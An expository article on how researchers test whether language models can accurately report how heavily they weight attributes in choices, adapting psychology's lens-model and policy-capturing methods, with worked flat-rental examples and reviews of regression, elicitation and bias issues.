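# Measuring whether language models know how they weight their inputs

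## What it means for a judge or a model to know its own weights

People use language models to compare loans, rank job applicants and choose between flats. Suppose someone gives a model the rent, light and noise level of two flats and asks which one to take. The model picks one. If the user then asks how much each fact counted, the model gives figures, such as half for noise, somewhat less for light and the rest for rent. Those figures may not match how it chose. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts since the 1950s, and their test can also be used on models. The researcher infers from many choices how much each fact counted, then compares the results with the figures the judge gives when asked.

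A *cue*, often called an "attribute", is one piece of information that may affect the judgment, such as a flat's rent or noise level. A *profile* is one case that the judge sees, with a value for each cue, such as a cheap flat with a dim living room on a quiet street. A *decision weight* is how much a change in one cue changes the judgment.

Suppose that each cue runs from 0 (the worst flat on the market) to 1 (the best), and that the model multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and picks the flat with the higher total. Its weights are 50 for cheapness, 30 for light and 20 for quiet, so going from the most expensive flat to the cheapest adds two and a half times as much to the total as going from the noisiest to the quietest. But when the user asks for its weights, the model gives 20 for cheapness, 30 for light and 50 for quiet.

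| Flat | Cheapness | Light | Quiet | Total with the weights in use (50, 30, 20) | Total with the weights the model reports (20, 30, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 56 | 47 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 59 | 65 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62 | 38 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 46 | 61 |

Both sets of weights favour B over A, so a researcher who saw only that choice could not tell whether the model's account was true. Between C and D, the model chooses C, but its own account implies D. That choice shows that the account is wrong but not what the correct weights are, so the method needs many choices among varied profiles. *Estimated weights* are the decision weights that a researcher infers from those choices, usually by regression. *Stated weights* are the ones the judge reports. *Self-insight* is the agreement between the two, and it is poor in this example because the model's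 account reverses the weights of cheapness and quiet.

*Worth the Weight* had 436 people and several commercial models choose between homes that differed on six attributes, then report how much weight they had given each one. In such work, people or models "know" their weights if they report them accurately, whether or not they are conscious of them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how heavily they weighed attributes such as natural light and quiet when choosing a condo, but took no position on whether the models introspected.

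Engineers also use the word "weights" for the numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program that a language model is. "Parameters" is a safer name for these numbers. A large model has billions of them and uses the same ones whether it is picking a flat or translating a poem. A decision weight, such as the weight on noise when picking a flat, describes how a person or a model behaves in one kind of task, and none of the parameters is that weight.

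### From the lens model to the fitted equation

The method began in research on perception. People cannot perceive an object's size or distance directly. They judge it from cues such as the retinal image, each of which sometimes misleads. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, drew this as a lens, with the object on one side, the perception on the other and the cues spread out between them. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider, who sketched it in private notebooks. Brunswik quantified the idea, which Heider had no interest in doing.

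In its modern form, the lens has the *criterion* on the left and the judgment on the right. The criterion is the true state of affairs, such as tomorrow's temperature. A line from the criterion to each cue shows how well that cue indicates the truth, and a line from each cue to the judgment shows how heavily the judge relies on that cue. The correlation between judgment and criterion measures the judge's accuracy.

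Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in a 1955 paper. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The clinicians' estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that Hammond also fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation was 0.85. This second result matters more for self-insight. A short formula could reproduce a clinician's judgments fairly well, whether or not the clinician was right about the patients. Hammond therefore proposed to treat the clinician as "an instrument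 to be understood".

The flat case has only the right half of the lens, because no fact settles which flat is correct. Hammond's school calls this the single-system design, and it is now the most common use of the lens model. One of Hammond's students had a case of it in 1954, in which clinicians predicted patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia and there was no objective outcome to check the predictions against. Self-insight requires only this half, because it is separate from judging well, and a judge may have either ability without the other.

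Estimating a judge's weights in this way is usually called "policy capturing", and sometimes "judgment analysis". Both terms date from personnel research in the early 1960s at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, where researchers wanted equations that would reproduce how counsellors matched recruits to jobs. In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*, Thomas Stewart objects to the first term. He would reserve "judgment analysis" for studies that also model the environment, the left half of the lens, so the flat case would count as policy capturing.

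Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that even an equation that predicted a judge's ratings perfectly would not show that anyone had "discovered" the mental process behind them. In his example, the ratings equal *X* + *Y*, the sum of two cues. As long as the sum is not negative, they also equal the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*. The two formulas describe different operations but give the same answers, so one could not tell from any number of judgments which formula the judge used.

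A *paramorphic representation* of a judge is an equation that reproduces the judgments without claiming to describe the steps that led to them. Hoffman took the term by analogy from mineralogy, where calcite that has formed from aragonite is called a "paramorph" of it. Both minerals are calcium carbonate, so a chemist who determines only their composition can't tell them apart, but their crystal structures differ.

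Real judgments raise the same difficulty. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, reported that some scores counted only in pairs and that middling values hardly counted. Hoffman built those features into an equation, and its output correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. The psychologist may still have thought in pairs and extremes, but nothing in the ratings favored that description over the weighted sum.

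Hammond himself overlooked the warning for a while. In 1964 he and his co-workers wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content". He later called his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission", since the lens model does not require it. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, make the more defensible claim that hundreds of studies have found such models useful, even if the models do not mirror the mental operations.

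When stated and estimated weights agree, the judge has correctly described how the cues affect the judgments, but may not have correctly described the steps in between. When they disagree, the error may be in the equation rather than the judge's report. For example, someone looking for a flat might reject everything above a certain rent and then choose by light alone. That person does not weigh and add the cues, so three weights would describe them badly however honest their report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, address this problem in people by allowing for several choice strategies before scoring anyone's self-report.

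Hoffman also posed the question of self-insight in the form that researchers still use, asking how closely a judge's description of how he uses information matches the description that regression gives. This replaced the question of whether a judge can validly describe how he uses information, which Hoffman thought was "probably unanswerable" as it stood. He had judges divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compared the points with the regression weights.

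### Knowing the answer, predicting the answer, knowing the weights

Researchers have studied two other kinds of self-knowledge in language models a good deal, and readers can easily mistake those results for results about weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) treats all three kinds separately.

One question is whether a model knows that its answer is correct. Researchers test this by asking the model how confident it is and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models this way. They stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. This kind of test can't be applied to the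 choice between flats, which has no correct answer. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence on trivia could still be wrong about how much weight it gives to noise when choosing a flat.

The other is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests whether a model can name the first, second or third word of an answer it has not yet given. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their measured behaviour (a correlation of 0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28).

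Even a model that predicted its own answers very well might not know its weights. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, it could work out the answer it would give and read off whatever the question asks for. In the flat example, the model could predict "B" this way, and "B" fits both sets of weights in the table. Some older results suggest that models can be better at predicting their outputs than at knowing how they reach them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Laine and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their own outputs somewhat well. But when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally, every model in the study was only marginally better than chance at predicting which one it would use. Those models are now several generations old, so the contrast is better evidence of a difference between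 the tasks than of what current models can do.

### How a language model arrives at a choice

A model's *context window* is the text it can draw on at one time, including the *prompt*, which a user or researcher supplies, and the model's own reply. If a model makes forty choices and then reports its weights in the same window, it can infer the weights from those choices, as any onlooker could. Plunkett and colleagues therefore collected choices and reports in separate windows, so that the model could not refer to its earlier choices when reporting its weights.

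At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the *sampling temperature* controls how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable piece; at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. A model that gives flat B a probability of 55% and a model that gives it 99% both answer "B" at temperature 0, so the *answer probabilities* show near-ties that the answers alone don't. Researchers can also check a model's statements against these probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared models' verdicts on whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's verdicts tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

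Many models write out *step-by-step reasoning* before they answer. That text becomes part of the model's context and can change the answer, so a model that has just reasoned about sleep may give noise more weight than it would if it answered at once. Estimated weights therefore apply only to one way of answering, with or without reasoning, and a fair test asks the model for the weights it uses when answering that way. Reasoning may also affect the report. When models guessed people's age at death, Michael and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and the true odds was 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models, though the two groups also differ in other ways. A model with room to reason could even imagine a series of choices and work out its weights from them, which would give correct figures indirectly.

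*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples, which changes its parameters. It lets researchers choose a model's preferences, which they could never do with human judges. Plunkett and colleagues drew sets of weights at random, generated 5,000 choices that followed from them, and trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on those choices. The weights never appeared in the training examples, so neither model could report them by repeating numbers from those examples.

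Researchers can use these tools to test whether a language model can report the weights behind its own choices, and whether it shows the same failures that psychologists found in people. The evidence on people is less settled than it once seemed. Doherty and colleagues write that even experienced experts have difficulty describing their own judgment policies, but Morris and colleagues found, across five studies of choices such as which home to rent, that people were often highly accurate in reporting their weights.

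## Estimating the weights in use

To estimate a judge's weights, a researcher first has to decide which cues to vary, because the weight of a cue that never changes can't be estimated. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people choose between homes that differed on six cues of the kind found in property listings, such as commute time, mortgage cost and school quality. They expressed the mortgage as a percentage of income so that differences in wealth would not distort its weight, and they left out photographs because a picture carries information about several cues at once. Each cue had five levels, chosen to avoid extremes such as a 20,000-square-foot house for a tenth of a person's income.

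People can take in only a limited number of cues at a time. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, by Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, reviews 30 studies of how doctors, nurses and medical students weigh clinical information. The studies used a median of 6.5 cues, and the reviewers repeat a rule of thumb that a case should have no more than six to eight. But Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which 16 insurance managers judged case files with 66 cues each.

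The judge can rate profiles one at a time or choose between them. Bachmann and colleagues recommend choices because rating and ranking assume too much about what people can do in their heads. The two formats can also produce different weights. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) tested four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of gambles. The models tended to choose a likely small gain over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Estimates based on the choices would therefore give probability a larger weight than estimates based on the prices. As with step-by-step reasoning, the request for stated weights has to match the format used for the estimates.

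### Fitting an equation

For ratings, researchers usually fit a *linear regression*. In the flat example it would be:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × cheapness + *b*₂ × light + *b*₃ × quiet + error

The computer picks the values of *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each cue runs from 0 to 1, so a *b*₁ of 50 means the cheapest flat gets 50 points more than the most expensive one if they are equally light and quiet.

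A choice between two flats has no rating to predict, only a probability. *Logistic regression* relates that probability to the differences between the flats:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃

Here *p* is the probability that the judge picks the first flat, and each *d* is the first flat's value on a cue minus the second's. The left-hand side, the *log-odds*, is zero when the judge is equally likely to pick either. Flat C beats flat D by 0.6 on cheapness, ties on light and loses by 0.7 on quiet. If the coefficients are 5 for cheapness, 3 for light and 2 for quiet, and *b*₀ is zero, the log-odds are 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, and the judge picks C 83% of the time. Between A and B the log-odds are −0.3, and the judge picks A 43% of the time.

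With coefficients of 10, 6 and 4, the judge would pick C over D 96% of the time, but cheapness would still count two and a half times as much as quiet. The ratios between the coefficients give the weights, and their overall size reflects how reliably the judge picks the flat with the higher total. The constant *b*₀ measures any preference for the first option regardless of its merits.

Economists often divide the other coefficients by the price coefficient, which cancels their overall size and expresses each one in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that chose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. GPT-4o's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth about HK$1,350 a night. In an earlier study of human guests, the figure was HK$437.

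Market researchers use a third method, *conjoint analysis*. Instead of one coefficient per cue, they estimate a separate *utility* for every level of every cue, which says how much that level adds to an option's appeal. They then turn the utilities into shares of 100:

weight of a cue = 100 × (its highest utility − its lowest utility) ÷ (the sum of these ranges over all cues)

If the utilities run from −2.0 to 2.0 for rent, from −1.2 to 1.2 for light and from −0.8 to 0.8 for noise, the ranges are 4.0, 2.4 and 1.6. They add up to 8, so the weights are 50, 30 and 20. The method works for a buyer who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large, a preference that a single coefficient for size would miss. But the formula uses only the highest and lowest utilities, so the weight doesn't show the shape of the preference between them or its direction. For example, a buyer who loves large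 gardens and one who hates them can get the same weight.

The shares also depend on the levels the researcher chose. Suppose the profiles covered only half the spread of rents, so the range for rent fell from 4.0 to 2.0. The weights would become 33, 40 and 27, and light would overtake rent, although the judge's tastes had not changed. The same applies to a regression whose cues are scaled from 0 to 1. A judge can therefore answer "How much does rent matter to you?" only for a specified range of rents.

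Cash and Oppenheimer had to estimate 30 utilities per buyer from only 14 choices, each among three homes. They used a *hierarchical Bayesian* procedure, which fills the gaps in one person's data with what the whole sample tends to prefer. The procedure needed about 200 people to work reliably. In *Worth the Weight*, Reusens and colleagues later gave language models the same kind of task. A single model under a single prompt has no wider sample to fill the gaps, so they fitted one set of coefficients to each combination of model and prompt and relied on more choices.

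### When cues go together

In most cities the cheap flats are also the noisy ones. This makes it hard to say how important each cue is, because measures of importance that agree when cues are uncorrelated can disagree when cues are correlated. The table assumes a judge who rates flats with weights of 50, 30 and 20 and makes no errors. It also assumes that the three cues vary equally and that light is uncorrelated with price and noise.

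| Measure of importance | Cheapness, no correlation | Quiet, no correlation | Cheapness, correlation of −0.6 with quiet | Quiet, correlation of −0.6 with cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-score weight | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Standardised weight | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Simple correlation with the rating | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Semipartial correlation | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

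The raw-score weight is the unstandardised regression coefficient. The standardised weight measures the same effect in standard deviations, so it changes whenever the spread of the ratings changes. The simple correlation ignores the other cues. Here it is negative for quietness even though the judge likes quiet flats, because the quiet ones are expensive and so get lower ratings. The semipartial correlation uses only the part of a cue that the other cues can't predict.

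*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for the raw-score weight, because it gives the expected change in the rating per unit of the cue and should not depend on how the cues correlate. Its experiment estimated the policies of 14 judges under three patterns of correlation. The raw-score weights did not change significantly, while the other three measures did. With only 14 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest change, but the algebra also supports this result. The choice of measure matters a good deal for self-insight, because a researcher who compared a judge's exactly correct report of 50, 30 and 20 with simple correlations would conclude that the judge was wrong about noise.

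Raw-score weights depend on units, so a weight per dollar of rent can't be compared with a weight per decibel. Plunkett and colleagues put all the weights on one scale by dividing the difference between two options on each cue by that cue's full range.

Correlation between cues also makes every estimate less precise. Compared with uncorrelated cues, two cues with a correlation of 0.6 require over 50% more cases to estimate their weights equally precisely, and two with a correlation of 0.95 require about ten times as many. Researchers usually address this by building profiles in which the cues vary independently. One way is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of cue levels.

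Brunswik objected to such designs. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains that he thought they "untie" cues that normally occur together and can create cases that could not exist, such as a bright flat on a silent street at the lowest rent in town. He wanted researchers to sample real situations and separate the cues in the analysis. In a 1944 study, he had an experimenter interrupt a student at random moments over four weeks and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

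A hiring study provides some evidence that he was right to worry. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 real résumés or profiles that listed the same information. The equations fitted the judgments of profiles better, and the recruiters agreed with one another more. But they also used the cues differently, so the better-fitting equations described a policy that they did not apply to résumés. Uncorrelated profiles are still reasonable for testing self-insight, as long as the judge reports the weights used on those profiles, but they can't show how the judge weighs cues in real applications.

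### How many cases, and how consistent a judge

A regression produces weights even from random answers. If a judge rated *n* profiles of *k* cues at random, the equation would still account for *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in the ratings on average. The insurance managers judged 200 files with 66 cues, so the equation would have accounted for about a third of the variation in random ratings, a multiple correlation of 0.58. The researchers therefore set aside another 160 files for testing, and the correlations on those files ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

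*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a recent example from the other half of the lens, where the equation predicts the truth instead of a judge's answers. The equation used 34 properties of 300 short chat messages as cues. Its correlation with the true authorship was 0.56 on the messages used to fit it but 0.40 on messages left out. A second analysis, of deceptive reviews, used only 15 cues, and the correlation barely fell, from 0.56 to 0.55.

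Published studies follow no common rule for the number of cases per cue. The insurance managers judged about three per cue, and the medical studies typically used about four. Accounting students in a 1989 study judged 160 job offers with 19 cues, or about eight per cue. But Cash and Oppenheimer argue that the hundred or more judgments common in older studies tired the human judges and pushed them towards shortcuts they would not normally use.

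Estimating the weights of an inconsistent judge takes more cases than estimating those of a consistent one. Doherty and colleagues use the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments as a measure of consistency, and treat the variation the equation doesn't explain as inconsistency. This works only if the equation has the right form, because a judge who applied a complicated rule perfectly would seem inconsistent if we fitted a simple equation. Repeated profiles avoid the problem, because a judge who rates the same apartment 70 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday is inconsistent under any equation. A study of academic salaries included 25 repeats among its 175 profiles for this purpose.

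Cash and Oppenheimer used another method to distinguish inconsistent judgment from poor measurement. Their participants chose again a day or two later, from new sets of homes, and the weights estimated from the two sessions correlated at only 0.47 on average. When the researchers simulated the second session as if everyone had followed their first-day preferences exactly, the correlation rose to 0.75. Much of the instability therefore came from the participants, although the simulation also shows that 14 choices would not recover the weights perfectly even from a perfectly consistent buyer.

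An inconsistent judge can appear to lack self-insight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists three reasons why stated and estimated weights might differ: the judge lacks insight, the judge is inconsistent, or the cues the researcher measured are not the qualities the judge had in mind.

### Shortcuts, combinations and checks

Some judges use a shortcut instead of weighing and adding the cues. Morris and colleagues mention "take the best", in which the judge decides on the most important cue alone and goes on to others only if the options tie. If that cue is rent, logistic regression would give it an enormous coefficient and the rest small ones. These coefficients would predict the choices well, but they would wrongly imply that a big enough advantage in light could make up for a higher rent. For other judges, the importance of one cue depends on another. They might, for example,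 care about light only if the flat is quiet. An equation can include such a rule by multiplying the two cues together, but six cues make 15 pairs, and each pair adds a coefficient to estimate.

A judge may also respond unevenly to a single cue. When negotiators re-enacted a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical, their ratings of possible contracts were nonlinear on some issues. A researcher can allow for this by giving each step on a cue its own coefficient. Freedman and Toni (2026) tried this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, using language models that chose between options such as two drugs described by their efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. For these models and problems, the added flexibility barely improved prediction. A plain weighted sum predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on problems not used to fit it, compared with 80.5% for a version with separate coefficients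 for small and large differences and 80.6% for a lookup table that allowed any combination of the four cues. The plain sum and the version with separate coefficients also yielded the same cue as the main reason for a choice in 96% of cases.

Freedman and Toni compared the 80.4% accuracy of the estimated weights with that of two simpler rules. Weighting all four cues equally predicted 69.2% of choices, about 11 percentage points fewer, and counting the cues on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The estimated weights left little room for improvement. Two versions of the same problem, reordered or simply asked again, got the same choice only 73% of the time, so an equation that ignored the presentation could not have predicted more than about 84% of choices.

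Testing an equation on the choices used to fit it overstates how well it predicts. Cash and Oppenheimer's weights predicted 93% of choices in the session used to estimate them but about 83% in the other session, where guessing would have predicted a third.

Good predictions on new cases don't prove that the judge used a particular cue, since that cue may only be correlated with one the judge did use. A more direct check is to change the cue and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this by deleting a cue from both options or by setting it to "medium" for both. Equalising is the cleaner method, because a model that sees no safety rating may guess one from the other cues. Applying both methods to each of four cues in 400 test prompts gave 3,600 prompts, including the originals. Changing the cues with larger estimated weights generally changed more choices. In another check,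 they replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging. According to the equation, this irrelevant cue was the main reason for a choice in under 2% of cases.

### What changes with a language model

Fatigue and memory of earlier cases aren't a problem with a language model, because the researcher can put each case in a fresh context. Studies of models therefore routinely use far too many cases for a person to judge. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment that used 150,000 requests to three models to study how models use evidence.

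A researcher with access to the answer probabilities can also estimate the weights from very few cases. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) estimated five weights from 16 decisions. Each decision entered the regression twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and each entry counted in proportion to the probability the model gave that answer. This preserves how close each decision was, which the choice alone doesn't show. If the log-odds followed the equation exactly, five suitably varied decisions would be enough to determine all five weights.

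How the options are presented can affect the answer as much as their content. Reusens and colleagues tested several small models and had to drop them, partly because they tended to pick whichever room was listed first. Llama 3.2 3B always did. The larger models had a milder form of the same bias. The published coefficients imply that being listed first was worth about HK$100 to HK$150 a night for Gemini-3.1-Pro. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was worth about HK$660 to HK$960 a night, depending on the run, which is more than the estimated value of a harbour view for that model.

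Researchers deal with this by showing every problem in several forms. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* shows a model each pair of hotels in both orders; in one example, GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel both times. Swapping the order does not separate a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A, since A normally comes first. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) labels the options J and P and varies the letters and the order independently. The order of the cues can matter too, and Freedman and Toni used four different orders across their problems.

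Rewording is harder to balance out, because there is no complete list of wordings. Reusens and colleagues' original prompt explained that the hotel club included breakfast and evening cocktails. When they cut the explanation, the implied value of club access fell by almost half for all three models. When they added boats and sunsets to the harbour view, its value nearly doubled for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since a club known to offer free breakfast is worth more than one with no description. Either way, a fair request for the model's weights should describe each cue in the same words used in the choices.

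At a sampling temperature of 0, a model will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so identical repeats make it look perfectly consistent. Changing the order or wording tests consistency better. Many versions of one problem are also less useful than many different problems. Freedman and Toni collected 4,800 choices for each model and subject, but these came from 400 underlying problems, each in four forms and sampled three times. Treating such answers as independent makes the estimates look too precise. Bachmann and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 medical studies they examined made the equivalent mistake by ignoring that the same person had judged many cases.

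Logistic regression has difficulty with very consistent judges. If a model always picks the cheaper flat, a larger coefficient for cheapness always fits its choices slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit. This problem, called *perfect separation*, occurs whenever some weighted sum of the cues predicts every choice, as it would for a model with fixed weights and no randomness. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini-3.1-Pro that the guest was a student on a tight budget, the model chose the cheapest room every time, so they could not estimate its weights.

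The remedy is to discourage large coefficients. A *penalty* lowers the fit's score as the coefficients grow, and a *prior* does much the same by treating very large values as improbable from the start. Plunkett and colleagues used a standard normal prior on each weight. Atkinson and colleagues used a penalty on the squared coefficients, set to be mathematically equivalent to that prior. They also needed it less, because probabilities that stop short of 0 and 100% can't be perfectly separated. Both methods pull the coefficients towards zero, most strongly when there are few choices, and may shrink some more than others. Atkinson and colleagues rescaled each set of weights so that the largest was 100, which undoes the overall shrinkage but not any change in the ratios between weights.

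| Study | Cues | Answers behind each set of weights | Equation | Check on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | 5 | 50 choices, or 100 for preferences the researchers had not trained | Logistic, with a standard normal prior | Comparison with the trained weights |
| Atkinson and colleagues | 5 | 16 decisions, with answer probabilities | Logistic, with a penalty and no constant | Comparison with the trained weights |
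| Freedman and Toni | 4 | 4,800 choices on 400 problems | Logistic, no penalty | Prediction of 1,200 new choices; cues removed or equalised |
| Reusens and colleagues | 7 | 240 choices | Multinomial logit (a logistic model that extends to more than two options), no penalty | Swapped options, new wordings and a new set of choices |

The two studies that used fine-tuning had the smallest samples, and the researchers could compare their estimates with the weights they had trained into the model. Plunkett and colleagues had no known weights to compare with for the preferences their models already had, and they doubled the number of choices there. Reusens and colleagues had none either, and they held out no choices for testing because they wanted to explain the models' choices rather than predict them. Their equations fitted well, especially for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but a good fit to the 240 choices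 used to estimate them is weaker evidence than Freedman and Toni's predictions of new choices. They could easily have held out a few dozen choices or collected more from the models.

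## Asking for the weights and scoring the answer

The weights a judge reports depend on how the researcher asks for them, and researchers score their match with the estimated weights in several ways. Suppose the estimated weights for cheapness, light and quiet are 50, 30 and 20. Under one common score, a judge who reports 90, 7 and 3 does slightly better than one who reports 45, 35 and 20, even though the second judge's numbers are closer to the estimates.

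### Forms of the question

Hoffman had his judges divide 100 points among the cues, and many researchers still use this method. Because the total is fixed, a judge who gives rent ten more points has to take them from light or noise. Other researchers have the judge rate each cue separately, for example from 1 to 9, which lets the judge call every cue very important. Cash and Oppenheimer used both formats with the same people. The points and the ratings agreed about equally well with the estimated weights. The average correlations were 0.54 for points and 0.50 for ratings in the first session, and 0.53 and 0.52 in the second.

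Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, found that the two formats produce very different profiles of weights. This is compatible with Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations, which compare people with one another on one cue at a time. If everyone's ratings are more even than their points, each person's profile differs between the formats, but how people compare on each cue can stay the same.

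Ranking the cues is easier still, but the researcher then has to turn the ranks into weights. A common formula for *k* cues is:

weight = (*k* + 1 − rank) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *k*)

With three cues this always gives 50%, 33% and 17%, however much the cues differ in importance. In the ratio method, the judge gives the least important cue a 10 and scores the others by how many times more important they are. Judges can also "price out" a cue by naming the amount of money worth as much as a standard improvement in it.

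John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, compared several of these formats with 17 students who had learned to price imaginary diamonds. A computer showed each student 100 diamonds, described by cut, colour, clarity and carat, and gave the true price after each guess. For the first nine students, the price was 400 × carat + 200 × cut + 100 × clarity + 50 × colour, plus a constant and some random error. The students never saw the formula. Afterwards they ranked the cues and gave ratios. Prices computed from the stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with prices computed from the true weights, for both ranks and ratios. For weights estimated from the students' own guesses, the median was 0.97.

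But three of the nine gave weights that fitted their own guesses poorly, although their guesses followed the formula well. All three named cut as the most important cue, when it was carat. In a second experiment, eight other students also priced out the cues and traded them off against the most important one. No format was consistently better than the rest, and the elaborate methods had no obvious advantage over a simple ranking, though eight people are too few to rule out modest differences.

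All these formats depend on everyone agreeing which end of a cue is better. Plunkett and colleagues trained models on random preferences, which were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so they used a scale from −100 to 100. The sign gives the direction of the preference, and the absolute value gives its strength.

Users are more likely to ask which cue mattered most, or why the model chose a particular flat. These questions can have different answers. In the earlier table of flats, A beats B by 0.4 on cheapness, which has a weight of 50, so A gains 20 points. B beats A by 0.7 on light, which has a weight of only 30, so B gains 21 points. Quiet adds 2 more points for B, which wins by 3. If the flats had been equally light, A would have won by 18. A model that explains its choice of B by the light is therefore right about this case, but it would be wrong to add that it gives light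 the most weight.

A researcher can score such explanations by asking how decisive each cue was in a single case and comparing the answers with these products of weight and difference. Asking only for the top cue is simpler but gives little information. If one judge gives cheapness and two other cues weights of 90, 7 and 3, and another gives them 34, 33 and 33, both should name cheapness. For the second judge, a small error in estimating the weights could also change which answer counts as correct.

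### Important in general, or over this range?

"How important is rent to you?" can mean importance in general or importance over the range of rents the judge has just seen. Goldstein (1990), in *Judgments of relative importance in decision making*, calls these the global and local interpretations. In the flat example, halving the spread of rents changed the weights from 50, 30 and 20 to 33, 40 and 27. A judge who saw the narrower range and still reported 50, 30 and 20 would be right about the market as a whole, but a researcher who compared this report with the local weights would conclude that the judge did not know which cue mattered most.

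People seem to answer this way. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of values, though the corresponding weights should have. People in a study with an unusually narrow range of rents would therefore tend to overstate the weight of rent, for a reason that has little to do with self-insight.

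Researchers have not agreed on one meaning either. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared several schools of research and found that almost all defined weight as relative importance but measured it differently. Some infer it from regression, some ask for ratings, and others look for pairs of options between which the judge is indifferent. He quotes the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, who warn that their scaling constants, which look just like weights, "do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes". The constants change with the range of values, like the weights in the flat example.

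The remedy is to include each cue's range in the question. In a *swing weight* question, the judge imagines a flat that is the worst in the set on every cue, then says how much it would be worth to move each cue to its best value. The question should also be about the judge's actual choices, not the judge's ideals, since someone may sincerely believe that noise ought to have counted for more than it did. Cash and Oppenheimer told people to look back on the weights they had used rather than say how important the cues now seemed.

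Plunkett and colleagues also asked models how heavily they had weighted each cue. The prompt showed one pair of options but not the full range of each cue, which the estimated weights are defined over. The models could have learned the ranges from the training examples for the preferences they were trained on, but they had to guess them for other kinds of choice. A bad guess would lower a model's score even if it knew its own preferences.

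### Asking a language model

Asking a model for its weights before it makes any choices would stop it from inferring the weights from those choices, but it might then adjust its choices to fit its report.

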